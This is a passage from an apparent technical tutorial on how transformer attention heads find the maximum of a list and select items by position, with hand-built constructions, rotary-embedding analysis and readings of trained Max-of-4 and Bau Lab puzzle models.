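Adding a constant to q makes the head attend most to the value closest to q plus that constant. In the example, replacing 2q with 2(q + 1) changes the scores to 5, 9, 0 and 8, so the 3 has the highest score. If the list doesn't contain q + 1, the value closest to it may be q itself, so finding the next larger item requires a one-sided comparison.

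A constant query can also find the maximum by matching, if its target lies above the whole range. With a target of 64, the score is 128k − k², which increases from k = 0 to k = 63, but the difference between consecutive scores shrinks from 127 at the bottom of the range to 3 at the top.

Matching by squared distance needs a very large spread in scores. When q is 0, the scores of 0 and 63 differ 3,969 times as much as the scores of 0 and 1, so separating 0 from 1 by 5.7 requires a spread of about 22,600. At the other extreme, each key could have a 1 in the entry for its integer and zeros elsewhere. All other integers would then score equally far below the match, so a spread of 5.7 would be enough, but the keys would need 64 entries.

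The same formula gives an OV circuit for the two-entry embedding. If the output logit of integer b is 2ab − b² when the head attends fully to token a, it is largest at b = a. With softmax, the model predicts the integer nearest to the attention-weighted average of the list. For the list 1, 3, 0, 2, the average is 2.49 at a step of 1, so the model outputs 2, which is wrong. At a step of 4, the average is 2.98 and the model correctly outputs 3.

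### Why the second largest needs another layer

A constant query with a rising key always ranks the largest token first, so it can't select the second largest. No other key works either, because in a one-layer model a token's score depends only on that token, its position and the last token. In the list 1, 2, 3, 0 the second largest item is the 2, so the 2 must score higher than the 3. If a 4 replaces the 1, the second largest item is the 3, which must now score higher than the 2, but both scores are the same as before.

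A head in a second layer can find the second largest value by penalizing the maximum, m, found by the first head. Suppose the embeddings have 64 additional entries, with a 1 in the token's own entry, and the first head copies these entries for m into a separate part of the residual stream at the last position. The second head's query can then encode m. Its score for token k is s · k, minus a penalty of 64s if k equals m. At s = 1, the scores on the list 1, 3, 0, 2 are 1, −61, 0 and 2, so the head attends most to the 2. If the list had two 3s, both would get the penalty, so the head finds the second largest distinct value.

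Aiming a matching head at m − 1, where m is the largest item, wouldn't reliably find the second-largest item. If the two largest items are 40 and 20, the target is 39, which is closer to 40 than to 20.

Leaks in the first layer carry over to the second. Suppose the three largest items are 63, 62 and 61, and the first head puts 99% of its weight on the 63 and 1% on the 62. The 62 then gets 1% of the penalty, or 0.64s, which cuts its lead over the 61 from s to 0.36s. With a 2% leak, the 61 would score higher than the 62. Veličković and colleagues note that such tasks may be hard to learn even for lists of the lengths used in training.

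### Number size in pretrained language models

Language models trained on ordinary text represent the size of numbers, but there is little evidence that their attention scores increase with size. One obstacle is that many models split numbers into digits. In such a model, no single token's embedding represents 63, so earlier layers have to compute the value from the digits before a key can encode it.

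Much of the recent research is about whether the spacing is linear or logarithmic. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) reduced the internal vectors of six models to one dimension and measured the factor by which the distance between successive powers of ten grows. A factor of 1 means logarithmic spacing, and 10 means linear spacing. The factor was between 0.54 and 1.33 along the direction in which the vectors varied most, and between 1.15 and 14.87 along a direction fitted to predict the numbers themselves. A key matrix can project onto any direction, so the first result doesn't mean a head's keys must be logarithmic.

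Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared the distances between whole vectors in the upper half of the layers of a Llama and a Mistral model. A logarithmic scale fitted these distances better than a linear one in every layer tested. Cacioli then shifted the vectors along a direction that encodes magnitude to see whether the model's comparisons changed. In early layers, this shift had about four times the effect of a shift in a random direction, but in later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had only 1.2 times the effect. The clearest logarithmic pattern may therefore have little to do with how the model compares numbers.

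Noise is a more serious problem for a max-finding head. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) used a linear projection to recover the logarithm of a number from a single layer of Mistral-7B, and they point out that the next layer's queries and keys could do the same. The median error was 2.3% of the number on synthetic prompts and 19% on scientific papers. Even the smaller error exceeds the 1.6% difference between 62 and 63. Multiplying the key by 77 would widen the gap between their scores to 1.236, but it would also turn a 2.3% error into a score error of about 1.8. Across the models tested in the paper, comparing two numbers by their recovered logarithms was no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. The same models compared numbers in matching notation without error, so they must use some other method.

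In the comparison circuits that researchers have traced, MLP layers compare the values. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Hanna and colleagues in which GPT-2 small completed sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Eight heads attend to the 32 whatever its value, and four MLP layers then raise the probability of later years.

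*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct divides the work similarly when asked for the maximum of two two-digit numbers. One head in layer 14 attends to the first number regardless of its size and copies it to the position of the second. There the two numbers lie along different directions of the residual stream, and 12 MLP neurons contribute much of the comparison, which yields the position of the larger number. Transplanting activations from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10 made the model answer 3, the first number. These experiments show that the components can change the answer, but the model may also have other ways of computing it.

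Attention scores do depend on size in one well-studied case, though the sizes are counts that the model itself keeps. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The query carries the number of characters in the current line, and the key carries the line width. In certain heads, the QK circuit matches these two values with a constant offset. It rotates one representation to align it with the other, so that the score is high when the count is slightly below the width. A linear projection recovers the character count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), but the counts lie on a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of the variation takes six dimensions. The extra dimensions let the model separate neighbouring counts without making the vectors very long.

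Given three numbers, Qwen does use attention to pick out the maximum, but the key apparently doesn't rise with the number. At the second and third numbers, its MLP layers compute a flag for whether that number is the largest so far. A later head, at the last token of the prompt, then attends to the position of the answer. The flags alone don't always identify the maximum, because in an ascending list every number is the largest so far. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model may choose the last position whose flag is set, but they did not work out how the head does this. A key that combined the flag with the position would be enough to select it.

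## Encoding position in queries and keys

To select an item by its place in the list instead of its value, a head needs keys that depend on position. In the first layer, a key without position information depends only on its token, so two copies of a token get the same score. If a list ends in two 3s, the last position can't attend more to the 3 before it than to itself. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, use this example to prove that a single head without position encoding can't reliably attend to the previous token. Several layers together might be able to, since a model can in principle compute positions from the mask.

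### The first and last positions

Suppose every embedding has an entry that holds the position j, counting from 1. A constant query γ and a key j give the attention score γj. This is the max-finding construction with positions in place of integers, so the last position scores highest and the scores fall by γ with each step back. Because the scores are evenly spaced, the total attention on positions before the last stays below e^(−γ) however long the list is. This bound is about 5% at γ = 3 and 1% at γ = 4.6. Changing the sign of the query selects the first position.

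A head can also mark the first position while giving all positions equal scores. Yang and colleagues do this with a value of 1 at odd positions and −1 at even ones. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its output is 1. At later positions the average is at most 1/3, and an MLP layer can map everything up to 1/3 to zero. A second head that averages this marker then outputs 1/i at position i.

In a language model, the last position a token can attend to is its own. To attend to the previous token, a head needs a score that peaks one position earlier, which a key that rises steadily with position can't produce.

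### Looking up a position

The squared-distance score for matching values also works for positions. If the query is γ · (2t, −1) and the key is (j, j²), the score is

γ(2tj − j²) = γt² − γ(t − j)²

The scores fall away from position t as γ(t − j)². With γ = 3 and t = 4 in a list of seven tokens:

| Position j | Score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2 | 36 | 0.000006 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.045 |
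| 4 | 48 | 0.909 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.000006 |
| 7 | 21 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

Nearly all the weight that misses the target goes to its two neighbours. A target at either end of the list has only one neighbour and gets 95% of the weight. Raising γ to 5.3 reduces the weight that misses a target in the middle of the list to 1%. If the query at position i uses t = i − 1, the head attends to the previous token.

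The query can also specify a position the model has computed. Yang and colleagues use this to count tokens, which attention can't do directly because it only averages. Suppose three of the first eight tokens meet some condition. A head that scores all eight equally outputs 3/8 at position 8. A second head at that position uses the query (3/8, 1/8) and the keys (2j, −j²), so its score is (6j − j²)/8, which is highest at j = 3. That score is only 1/8 higher than the scores at j = 2 and j = 4, so the scores have to be multiplied by 24 to widen the gap to 3. If the value at each position is the position number, the output is then close to 3.

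### Why the error does not grow with length

Hard attention would output exactly the target's value. Soft attention loses a share of that value equal to the leaked mass and replaces it with the same share of other values, so the error is at most twice the leaked mass times v_max, the largest absolute value in the list. When the scores fall by at least γ with each step away from the target, the leaked mass is below 2e^(−γ), which gives Yang and colleagues the bound

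error ≤ 4 · e^(−γ) · v_max

The length n does not appear because the other items' contributions shrink geometrically with distance. Lookup scores meet the condition because a squared whole number is never smaller than the number itself.

At γ = 3, the bound is 0.199 · v_max. Yang and colleagues choose γ = 3 in several constructions because 0.199 is less than 1/4. If the values are 0 for false and 1 for true, an MLP layer can round the output to exactly 0 or 1, so the error does not carry over to the next layer.

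The bound is useless for the counting head, where the values are the positions themselves. In a list of 1,000 tokens v_max is 1,000, so the bound at γ = 3 is 199. For this case Yang and colleagues prove a separate bound of 1.5 · e^(−γ), valid for γ ≥ 1. A token at distance k shifts the average by k times its weight, and its weight is at most e^(−γk²), which shrinks much faster than k grows. Tokens on opposite sides of the target shift the average in opposite directions, so the error is no larger than the contribution of one side:

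e^(−γ) + 2e^(−4γ) + 3e^(−9γ) + …

Comparing the terms after the first with an integral shows that they add up to at most e^(−γ)/(2γ), which is half the first term when γ is 1. At γ = 3, the bound on the error is 0.075. The actual error is largest, at 0.047, when the target is at one end of the list. In the middle, the contributions from the two sides nearly cancel.

### Breaking ties by position

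The position terms in trained max-finding heads are negligible. Other heads may need to break ties by position, such as a head that attends to the most recent copy of a token to retrieve what followed it.

Adding j/(2n) to the scores and multiplying them by 2nγ, as described earlier, gives the rightmost of two neighbouring tied tokens a lead of γ. For the list 1, 3, 3, 2, n is 4, so the added term is j/8, and with γ = 3 the multiplier is 24:

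| Token | Score plus j/8 | Weight | Score × 24 | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.125 | 0.044 | 27 | below 10⁻²³ |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.367 | 78 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 3.375 | 0.416 | 81 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.173 | 60 | below 10⁻⁹ |

Subtracting j/8 instead gives final scores of 21, 66, 63 and 36, so the first 3 gets 95% of the weight.

After scaling, any token whose original score was at least 1 below the maximum scores at least γ(n + 1) below the winner. Every token at distance k therefore scores at least γk below the winner, as the bound of 4 · e^(−γ) · v_max requires.

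When a model generates text one token at a time, the list's final length isn't known in advance, so Yang and colleagues subtract 1/j from the score, which again favours later positions. The terms for positions 999 and 1,000 differ by only about one millionth, so the multiplier has to be γn² instead of 2nγ.

Tie-breaking also provides a way to build a previous-token head without j² in its keys. One head scores even positions above odd ones and breaks ties in favor of the rightmost position. A second head scores odd positions above even ones and breaks ties the same way. At position 5 in a list of eight, with γ = 3, the first head's scores for positions 1 to 5 are −21, 30, −15, 36 and −9. Position 4 has the highest score, 6 above position 2, and gets 99.8% of the weight. An MLP layer then keeps the first head's output at odd positions and the second head's output at even ones.

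### The cost of bounded embeddings

An embedding entry that holds the position j grows without limit as the list gets longer. Dividing it by the list length n keeps it bounded but moves neighbouring positions closer together. *Transformers as Transducers* uses embeddings that hold j/n and (j/n)² for its lookup. The score is then (2tj − j²)/n², so the target position t outscores its neighbours by only 1/n². If several positions can store the number the head is looking for, the paper breaks the tie with j/(2n³), which is too small to override that gap.

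| Purpose | Term in the score | Gap between neighbours | Multiplier for a gap of 3 at n = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last position | j/n | 1/n | 3,000 |
| Tie-breaking, known length | j/(2n) | 1/(2n) | 6,000 |
| Tie-breaking, unknown length | −1/j | about 1/n² | 3 million |
| Lookup | (2tj − j²)/n² | 1/n² | 3 million |
| Tie-breaking within a lookup | j/(2n³) | 1/(2n³) | 6 billion |

Making the list 100 times longer raises the multiplier by a factor of 100 in the first two rows, 10,000 in the next two and a million in the last. The multiplier can come from larger position embeddings or from a lower temperature. For previous-token heads and rightmost matches, Yang and colleagues use either bounded embeddings with a temperature of 1/n or an embedding entry of size n with a temperature of 1. They use a lemma by Michael Hahn to argue that this factor can't grow more slowly than n.

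Numerical precision sets another limit. Near 1, standard 32-bit arithmetic can't distinguish numbers that differ by less than about 6 × 10⁻⁸. At n = 1,000, neighbouring values of j/(2n³) differ by 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so rounding can erase the tie-breaker before any multiplier is applied. The construction is part of a proof about exact hard attention, so it doesn't have to work on real hardware.

### Previous-token heads under rotary embeddings

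Many language models, including Gemma and Llama, encode position with rotary embeddings, which act on the queries and keys. The model splits each query and key into pairs of entries and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position i, it rotates the first pair by i radians and each later pair by a smaller angle, down to about i/10,000 radians for the last. The dot product of two rotated vectors depends on the difference between their angles, so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens.

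Barbero and colleagues build a previous-token head by making every query the same vector ψ and every key a copy of ψ already rotated by one step. At position i − 1, the key gets another i − 1 steps of rotation, for a total of i. The query at position i also gets i steps, so the two vectors line up. If ψ has a single pair that rotates by g radians per token, a token s positions from the target gets the score

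A · cos(sg), where A = ‖ψ‖²/√d

No other token ties with the target at g = 1, because no whole number of radians except 0 is a multiple of a full turn. Some come very close, though:

| Distance from target | Gap | A needed for a gap of 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.46 · A | 10 |
| 6 | 0.040 · A | 115 |
| 44 | 0.00016 · A | 29,000 |
| 710 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ · A | 2.5 billion |

The theorem accordingly fixes a maximum length first and then makes ψ long enough for it.

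Using several pairs removes these distant near-ties, because pairs that rotate at different speeds rarely realign at the same time. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) found in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* that when the squared length of ψ is divided equally among the pairs, positions four or more steps from the target reach at most 67 to 79% of the peak score, depending on the setting. The target's neighbours then have the scores closest to its own, because the slow pairs hardly rotate in one step. With 32 pairs, the gap to a neighbour is 0.034 · A, and A must be about 156 to limit the leak to 1%. Putting more of the squared length into fast pairs widens this gap, but leaves less for the slower pairs that distinguish the target from distant tokens.

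Trained models appear to make a similar compromise. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct that attend a fixed distance back, more than 500 tokens in some Qwen heads. Before rotation, the queries and keys in these heads point in nearly the same direction whatever the token, as in the construction. The fast and medium-speed pairs produce the peak, and the slow ones contribute little. The pattern persists on random text, so it doesn't depend on what the tokens mean.

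### What limits the gap

*Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) proves that the cap the query and key matrices place on the scores still holds at every position, because rotation doesn't change a vector's length. The paper also gives a tighter cap based on the product of the two matrices, but it depends on a condition on the rotations that the paper checks in three models and doesn't prove. The one-pair head above violates this condition. Its query and key are one radian apart before rotation, so the tighter cap would be 0.54 · A, but the target's score is A.

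In practice, the pairs have moderate lengths. Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token and one in the last layer that attends to the current token. In the last-layer head, no query or key pair is longer than 10. Gemma's head dimension is 256, so scores are divided by 16 and one pair can add at most 10 × 10/16 = 6.25 to a score. A large gap between scores therefore needs several pairs.

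Singh and colleagues trained single heads to copy the token one, two or three positions back, on lists of 8 to 16 tokens. With rotary embeddings, the heads' attention peaked at the correct distance in every run, even on lists of 48 tokens, though the peak was lower on longer lists. For a distance of three, their fitted curve gives the target 87% of the attention weight at length 16 and 69% at length 48. Softmax would give about the same weights if the target's score were about 4.6 higher than every other token's. Heads with learned position embeddings dropped almost to chance beyond length 16, because training had never adjusted the vectors for those positions.

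The heads trained on the previous token did not quite follow the construction. The average query and key favoured the current token, and a separate term that depends on the token's content suppressed it. The same study tested ALiBi, which lowers the score by a fixed amount per step of distance. ALiBi reached about 97% accuracy at one position back but only 11 to 13% at two, where chance is 5%. Because its position term only falls with distance, it can't single out a position in the middle.

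*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, 2025) formally defines attending by position and attending by content, and proves that the two are mutually exclusive. It links attending by position to fast pairs and attending by content to slow pairs. Some heads may fit neither definition. For example, Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start of the text.

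A max-finding head attends by content, so its key should go in the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions, but even that pair rotates. Suppose each number's score is proportional to its value and the slowest pair turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token. The score of a token D positions back is then multiplied by cos(D/10,000). A 63 more than about 1,780 tokens back scores lower than a 62 right next to the query, and the head picks the wrong number. Increasing the scale doesn't help, because it multiplies both scores equally. In Llama 3, the slowest pair turns by roughly 1/500,000 of a radian per token, which raises that distance to about 89,000 tokens.

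Barbero and colleagues propose leaving the slowest pairs unrotated, which would remove the problem for a key stored in those pairs. When they trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with a quarter of the pairs unrotated, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 4.463 to 4.441 on one dataset and barely changed on another. The models had a context of 8,000 tokens, and they did not test whether any head found maxima more accurately.

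## Training a max-of-list head and reading its weights

The heads built so far had weights chosen by hand for a known purpose. A trained head starts from random weights, and training adjusts them only to make the correct answers more probable. Finding out whether the head uses a constant query, a rising key and a copying OV circuit requires reading its trained weights.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of their Max-of-4 model, each from a different random seed. Each model trained on 384,000 random lists, about 2.3% of the 16.8 million possible, in 3,000 steps of 128 lists. One run took less than an hour on a single processor. The models' average accuracy over all possible lists was 99.92%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Since no model can score above 100%, a spread this wide means some models did much worse than average.

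The same design also worked on longer lists. Models trained on lists of 5, 10 and 20 integers reached about 99.9%, 99.9% and 99.5% accuracy. These figures are estimates from samples, because there are too many possible lists to test them all.

### Reading the weights step by step

The first step in reading the weights is to multiply out the QK and OV circuits and the direct path. The next is to separate position from token identity using the average position embedding, as described earlier. The remaining positional part goes into two small tables, one for the attention scores and one for the head's output.

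Singular value decomposition then breaks the QK table into a sum of simpler tables. Each is a column times a row, both of unit length, multiplied by a number called the singular value. In the Max-of-4 models, the largest singular value averages about 7,800 and the second largest about 13, or about 1,380 and 2.3 after the table is divided by the square root of the head dimension. If the second component were spread evenly over the 64 × 64 entries, it would change each attention score by only 0.04, so the circuit is very close to rank one, like the hand-built head with a constant query.

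The column of the leading component shows how the scores depend on the query token. The squares of its 64 entries must add up to 1, so if the entries were all equal, each would be 0.125. Their average is 0.1243, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.013, or 11% of the average. For a query token whose entry is two standard deviations below the average, the scores rise by about 0.97 per integer, compared with the overall average of 1.236. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the measured steps averaged 1.22 with a standard deviation of 0.13, also 11%.

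The row of the leading component shows how the scores depend on the key token, and rises steadily from 0 to 63. (Software may flip the signs of both the row and the column, so that the row falls and the column is negative, but the scores are the same.) At a step of 1.236, a single rival one below the maximum gives a leaked mass of 22.5%, and three such rivals give 47%. The trained heads are much less sharp than one designed for a 1% leak, which needs a step of 5.7.

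In the OV table, the diagonal entries are on average 21.7 higher than the others in their row. The gap to the highest other entry is smaller, typically about 7 in the closely examined model.

Copying fails for the smallest tokens, probably because lists with such small maximums are rare in the training data. The diagonal entry is consistently the largest in its row only for tokens from about 7 upwards, though this cutoff varies between models. Only 2,401 of the possible lists contain nothing above 6, and a model would see about 55 of them in training, compared with about 23,400 lists whose maximum is 63. Because these lists are so rare, the failure has little effect on accuracy. An average error rate of 0.08% amounts to about 13,400 lists, so most errors must involve larger numbers.

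The last step is ablation, which means removing a component to see whether the model still works. The position term in the attention scores averages 0.31, a quarter of the difference in score between neighbouring integers. When Gross and colleagues set it to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so the models don't need the order of the list to find the maximum. The term may still affect individual lists, because removing it could correct some answers and spoil others while barely changing the average.

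Gross and colleagues also regard the direct path as negligible, since its entries have an average size of 2.54. That is small compared with the average lead of 21.7 in the OV circuit, but less so compared with a lead of 7. Much of the direct path is a fixed preference for larger numbers, which helps because they are more often the maximum. The direct path also slightly favors the last token. Replacing each of its rows with the average row had little effect on the accuracy they could prove.

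### A QK table without position embeddings

Leaving position embeddings out of the QK table can make a working head look random. In a one-layer model trained on pairs of integers from 0 to 63, the last position clearly gave more attention to the larger integer, but the QK table computed from the token embeddings alone had no recognisable pattern. When the last position's embedding was added to the query and the first position's to the key, the scores rose with the key token's value.

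Expanding the attention score shows where the pattern was. Let e_q and e_k be the embeddings of the query and key tokens, p and r the embeddings of their positions, and M the product of the query and key matrices, including the square-root scaling. Then

(e_q + p) M (e_k + r)ᵀ = e_q M e_kᵀ + p M e_kᵀ + e_q M rᵀ + p M rᵀ

The first table contained only the first term. The last two terms don't depend on the key token, so they can't make the scores rise along a row. The rise must therefore come from the second term, in which the last position supplies a constant query.

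An extreme case is the hand-built two-entry head with the constant moved from the token embeddings to the last position, so that token t has the embedding (0, t) and the last position has (1, 0). If the table is computed from the token embeddings alone, every query is 0, so every entry in the table is 0 too. When the last position's embedding is included, every row is 0, 5.7, 11.4 and so on, and the head works perfectly.

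The opposite mistake is to interpret a pattern that doesn't affect how the head ranks tokens at a given position. A term that depends only on the query token and the key's position creates such a pattern by shifting a whole row of the table by the same amount. This shift can dominate a colour plot or the leading singular value. Subtracting each row's average before plotting or decomposing the table removes it.

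### Why the score gap stays finite

The loss measures how far the model is from giving the correct answer with certainty. If the OV circuit copies correctly, a larger step between neighbouring scores keeps lowering the loss, so no finite step is best. Training still stops at a step of 1.236 in the Max-of-4 models, and a simplified calculation suggests why.

Take the list 63, 62 and suppose the OV circuit adds 21.7 to the attended token's own output logit and nothing to the others. With a step of s, the leaked mass is λ = 1/(1 + eˢ), and the output logit of 63 exceeds that of 62 by 21.7 · (1 − 2λ). Let p be the probability of answering 63 when 62 is the only alternative. The loss is −ln p, and as s increases it falls at the rate

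43.4 · λ(1 − λ) · (1 − p)

| Step s | Leaked mass λ | Probability of error, 1 − p | Rate at which the loss falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.25 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 1.236 | 22.5% | 0.000007 | 0.00005 |
| 5.7 | 0.3% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The factor λ(1 − λ) shrinks with the leak, but at a step of 1.236 it has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.17. Most of the gradient's decline comes from 1 − p, because the correct output logit is already far enough ahead to make the answer almost certain, even with more than a fifth of the attention in the wrong place. Real OV circuits have closer competitors than this one, so their gradients stay large for longer, but they eventually shrink for the same reason. The loss doesn't penalize the leak directly, so training widens the gap only until the answers are almost certain.

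Once the leak is small, the rate is proportional to e^(−s). Under plain gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the step then grows with the logarithm of training time, so each further increase of 2.3 in the step takes about ten times as long as the one before.

Gross and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so small gradients slow training less. This also limits how fast weights can grow. At their learning rate of 0.001, a weight moves by at most roughly 0.001 per step, or about 3 over the whole run.

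AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. This run was too short for decay to lower the attention scores much, though decay is the usual explanation for moderate scores. With a decay setting of 0.01, each weight shrinks by one part in 100,000 per training step, or 3% over 3,000 training steps. An attention score is a product of four matrices (the embedding matrix counts twice), so decay alone would lower it by about 11%. The short training run and the nearly solved task probably did more to keep the step at 1.236.

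In a longer run, weight decay would set a limit. Suppose that the step is the product of one query weight a and one key weight b, and that training adds a penalty of (δ/2) · (a² + b²) to the loss. For a given step s = ab, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal, and it then comes to δs. If the rest of the loss falls as c · e^(−s), the total is lowest at

s = ln(c/δ)

With c = 1 and δ = 0.01, the step settles at 4.6. Making the penalty ten times weaker raises it by only 2.3, to 6.9. (AdamW applies its decay separately from the gradient, so the formula is only a rough guide to it.)

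The training lists also affect which gaps widen, because training doesn't directly push the model to separate two integers that never appear together. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Transformers*, Thaker trained models on lists of two or three numbers and held back some lists for testing. Accuracy levelled off at about 96%, and the errors usually involved close numbers, such as answering 44 for the list 44, 45, 15. On one list that the model got wrong, it split its attention between the two close numbers.

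A second model, trained on random lists of up to ten numbers padded with zeros, reached 99.92%. Thaker suggests that the second model's training data included close numbers together in other lists, whereas the first model's data lacked some pairs. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in list length and in how Thaker generated the data.

### The direction in which the weights grow

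Without weight decay, the weights can keep growing, and every score gap grows with them. The theory of max-margin token selection concerns the direction of the weights, meaning their proportions to one another, as they grow. Its central idea is that the best direction makes the smallest gap as large as possible.

Suppose a head has a constant query, fixed embeddings and an OV circuit that copies correctly. Let the score of token t be k · e_t, where e_t is its embedding and k is the vector that training adjusts. For each direction of k, let γ be the smallest score gap between a maximum and a rival when k has length 1. When k has length B, the smallest gap is Bγ.

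When the leaks are small, the loss that attention can still remove is roughly proportional to the total leak over the training lists. The lists with the smallest gap leak the most, so this total lies between two fixed multiples of e^(−Bγ). As B grows, a direction with a larger γ eventually has a lower total than one with a smaller γ, even if it leaks more on most lists. The best direction for a given length therefore approaches the one with the largest γ. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of data, solves the same kind of problem.

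Take three tokens, 0, 1 and 2, with the embeddings (0, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1). The two directions in the table both rank them correctly:

| Direction of k | Gap between 0 and 1 at length 10 | Gap between 1 and 2 at length 10 | Leak on the list 1, 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 17.9 | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| (1, 2) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0.013% |

The direction (2, 1) points at the embedding of token 2, but it uses too much of its length to separate a pair that is already easy to separate. The max-margin direction (1, 2) gives more weight to the second entry, which distinguishes token 1 from token 2.

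If the key of each integer is a separate number that training can set freely, the same principle leads to evenly spaced keys centred on zero. For gaps of at least 1, the 64 numbers with the smallest sum of squares are −31.5, −30.5 and so on up to 31.5. The trained Max-of-4 heads come close to this pattern. If the query were constant and the scores were centred and exactly evenly spaced, a step of 1.236 would give a leading singular value of about 8,270. The measured value is 7,800, which is 6% lower. This close match doesn't confirm that the heads reached a max-margin solution, because 3,000 training steps are far from the limit the theory describes.

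The heads also order more tokens than the task requires. When the last token is 63, it is the maximum, so in the row for query 63, only 63 has to score highest, and the order of the smaller integers does not matter. In the trained models, the scores in that row still increase with the integer across the whole row, as they do in the other rows. This is what one would expect if all queries share a single key direction.

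The argument identifies the best weights at each length but does not show that gradient descent finds them. The loss is not convex in the attention parameters, so the weights that descent reaches can depend on where it starts. The OV circuit also changes during training. If its entries grow quickly, the correct answers lead by a wide margin early on, and little gradient is left to sharpen the attention.

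### The Bau Lab models

Two more max-finding models come from Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series in which entrants work out the algorithm inside a small trained network. The lab provides the weights and training code. The April 2026 puzzle, *Max of List*, has two attention-only models, both of which the lab describes as 100% accurate. Model 1a has one layer and takes numbers from 0 to 9, each as a single token. Model 1b has two layers and takes numbers from 0 to 99, each split into a tens digit and a ones digit.

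Submissions closed on 30 April 2026, but published solutions are hard to find. An unsigned analysis, *How to read Head 3's OV matrix after finding max-selective attention*, covers part of model 1a. The model has a width of 64 and four heads, and its answer comes from a marker token placed after the digits. The query token is therefore the same for every list, which gives the heads a constant query without any further training. The analysis measured attention from the marker on 10,000 sampled lists:

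| Head | Share of lists where the most-attended digit is a maximum | Average weight on maxima | Average weight on special tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 51% | 0.175 | 0.824 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 61% | 0.439 | 0.557 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.990 | 0.002 |

The analysis focuses on head 3, which does by itself what the single head does in Max-of-4. Heads 0 and 2 may matter too. Head 2 puts an average of 0.443 of its attention weight on digits, including 0.439 on maxima. That is 99% of its weight on digits, and the share for head 0 is about the same. Apparently, these heads attend to the largest digit on some lists and to special tokens on the rest. They could be helping with only some of the digits. Zeroing each head in turn would show how much the answer depends on head 3.

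High attention on the maximum also doesn't show that the head copies what it attends to, which is the other half of the task. The analysis describes the right test, looking for a strong diagonal in head 3's OV circuit, but gives no result. The example lists have five digits, so there are only 100,000 possible lists of that length, and the attention could be checked on all of them instead of a sample.

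No solution to model 1b seems to have been published. The task is harder because the model has to consider the two digits of a number together. In the list 47, 52, 39, 58, the largest tens digit is 5 and the largest ones digit is 9, but the maximum is 58. In a one-layer model, the attention score of a ones digit can't depend on the tens digit before it.

Two layers allow a simple solution. A previous-token head in the first layer copies each tens digit a to the position of its ones digit b. A head in the second layer then uses a constant query and the key 10a + b, and copies both digits of the number with the highest score. With a step of 5.7 per unit, the scores have a range of 564.

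The first layer would have to be very accurate. Suppose the previous-token head puts 99% of its weight on the tens digit and 1% on the ones digit, and copies digits as plain numbers. For 49, the copied tens digit is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 9 = 4.05, so the key is 10 × 4.05 + 9 = 49.5. For 50, the copied tens digit is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 0 = 4.95, so the key is 10 × 4.95 + 0 = 49.5. The second head gives both numbers the same score, however much it scales the keys. A model that stores each digit in its own direction could avoid this problem.

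In Thaker's experiments with longer numbers, models had to find the larger of two five-digit numbers written one digit per token. The first model's accuracy settled at about 60%, and its wrong answers mixed digits from both numbers. For 80828 and 31326 it answered 81826, taking each digit from the same position in one of the two numbers. With two heads and two layers, accuracy rose to almost 100%. Thaker increased both at once, so the result doesn't show whether the second layer or the second head made the difference.

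Reading model 1b's weights would show which method it uses. If it follows the two-layer construction, a first-layer head will attend from each ones digit to the token before it. In the second layer, the score will rise more than nine times as fast with the tens digit as with the ones digit, since otherwise 49 would score at least as high as 50.

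## When leaked attention changes the answer

The trained Max-of-4 heads can leak nearly half their attention when several other items are just below the maximum, yet the models answer almost every list correctly. The leak rarely changes the answer because the model is correct whenever the true maximum has the largest output logit. Leakage matters more when a head's output is read as a number, such as a weighted average of the list, because all the leaked weight lowers that number.

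### The margin over a rival

Let m be the true maximum, k any other integer and q the last token. Write OV[a, b] for the OV circuit's entry in row a and column b, and D[q, b] for the direct path's contribution to the output logit of b. Leaving out the small position terms, the output logit of m exceeds that of k by

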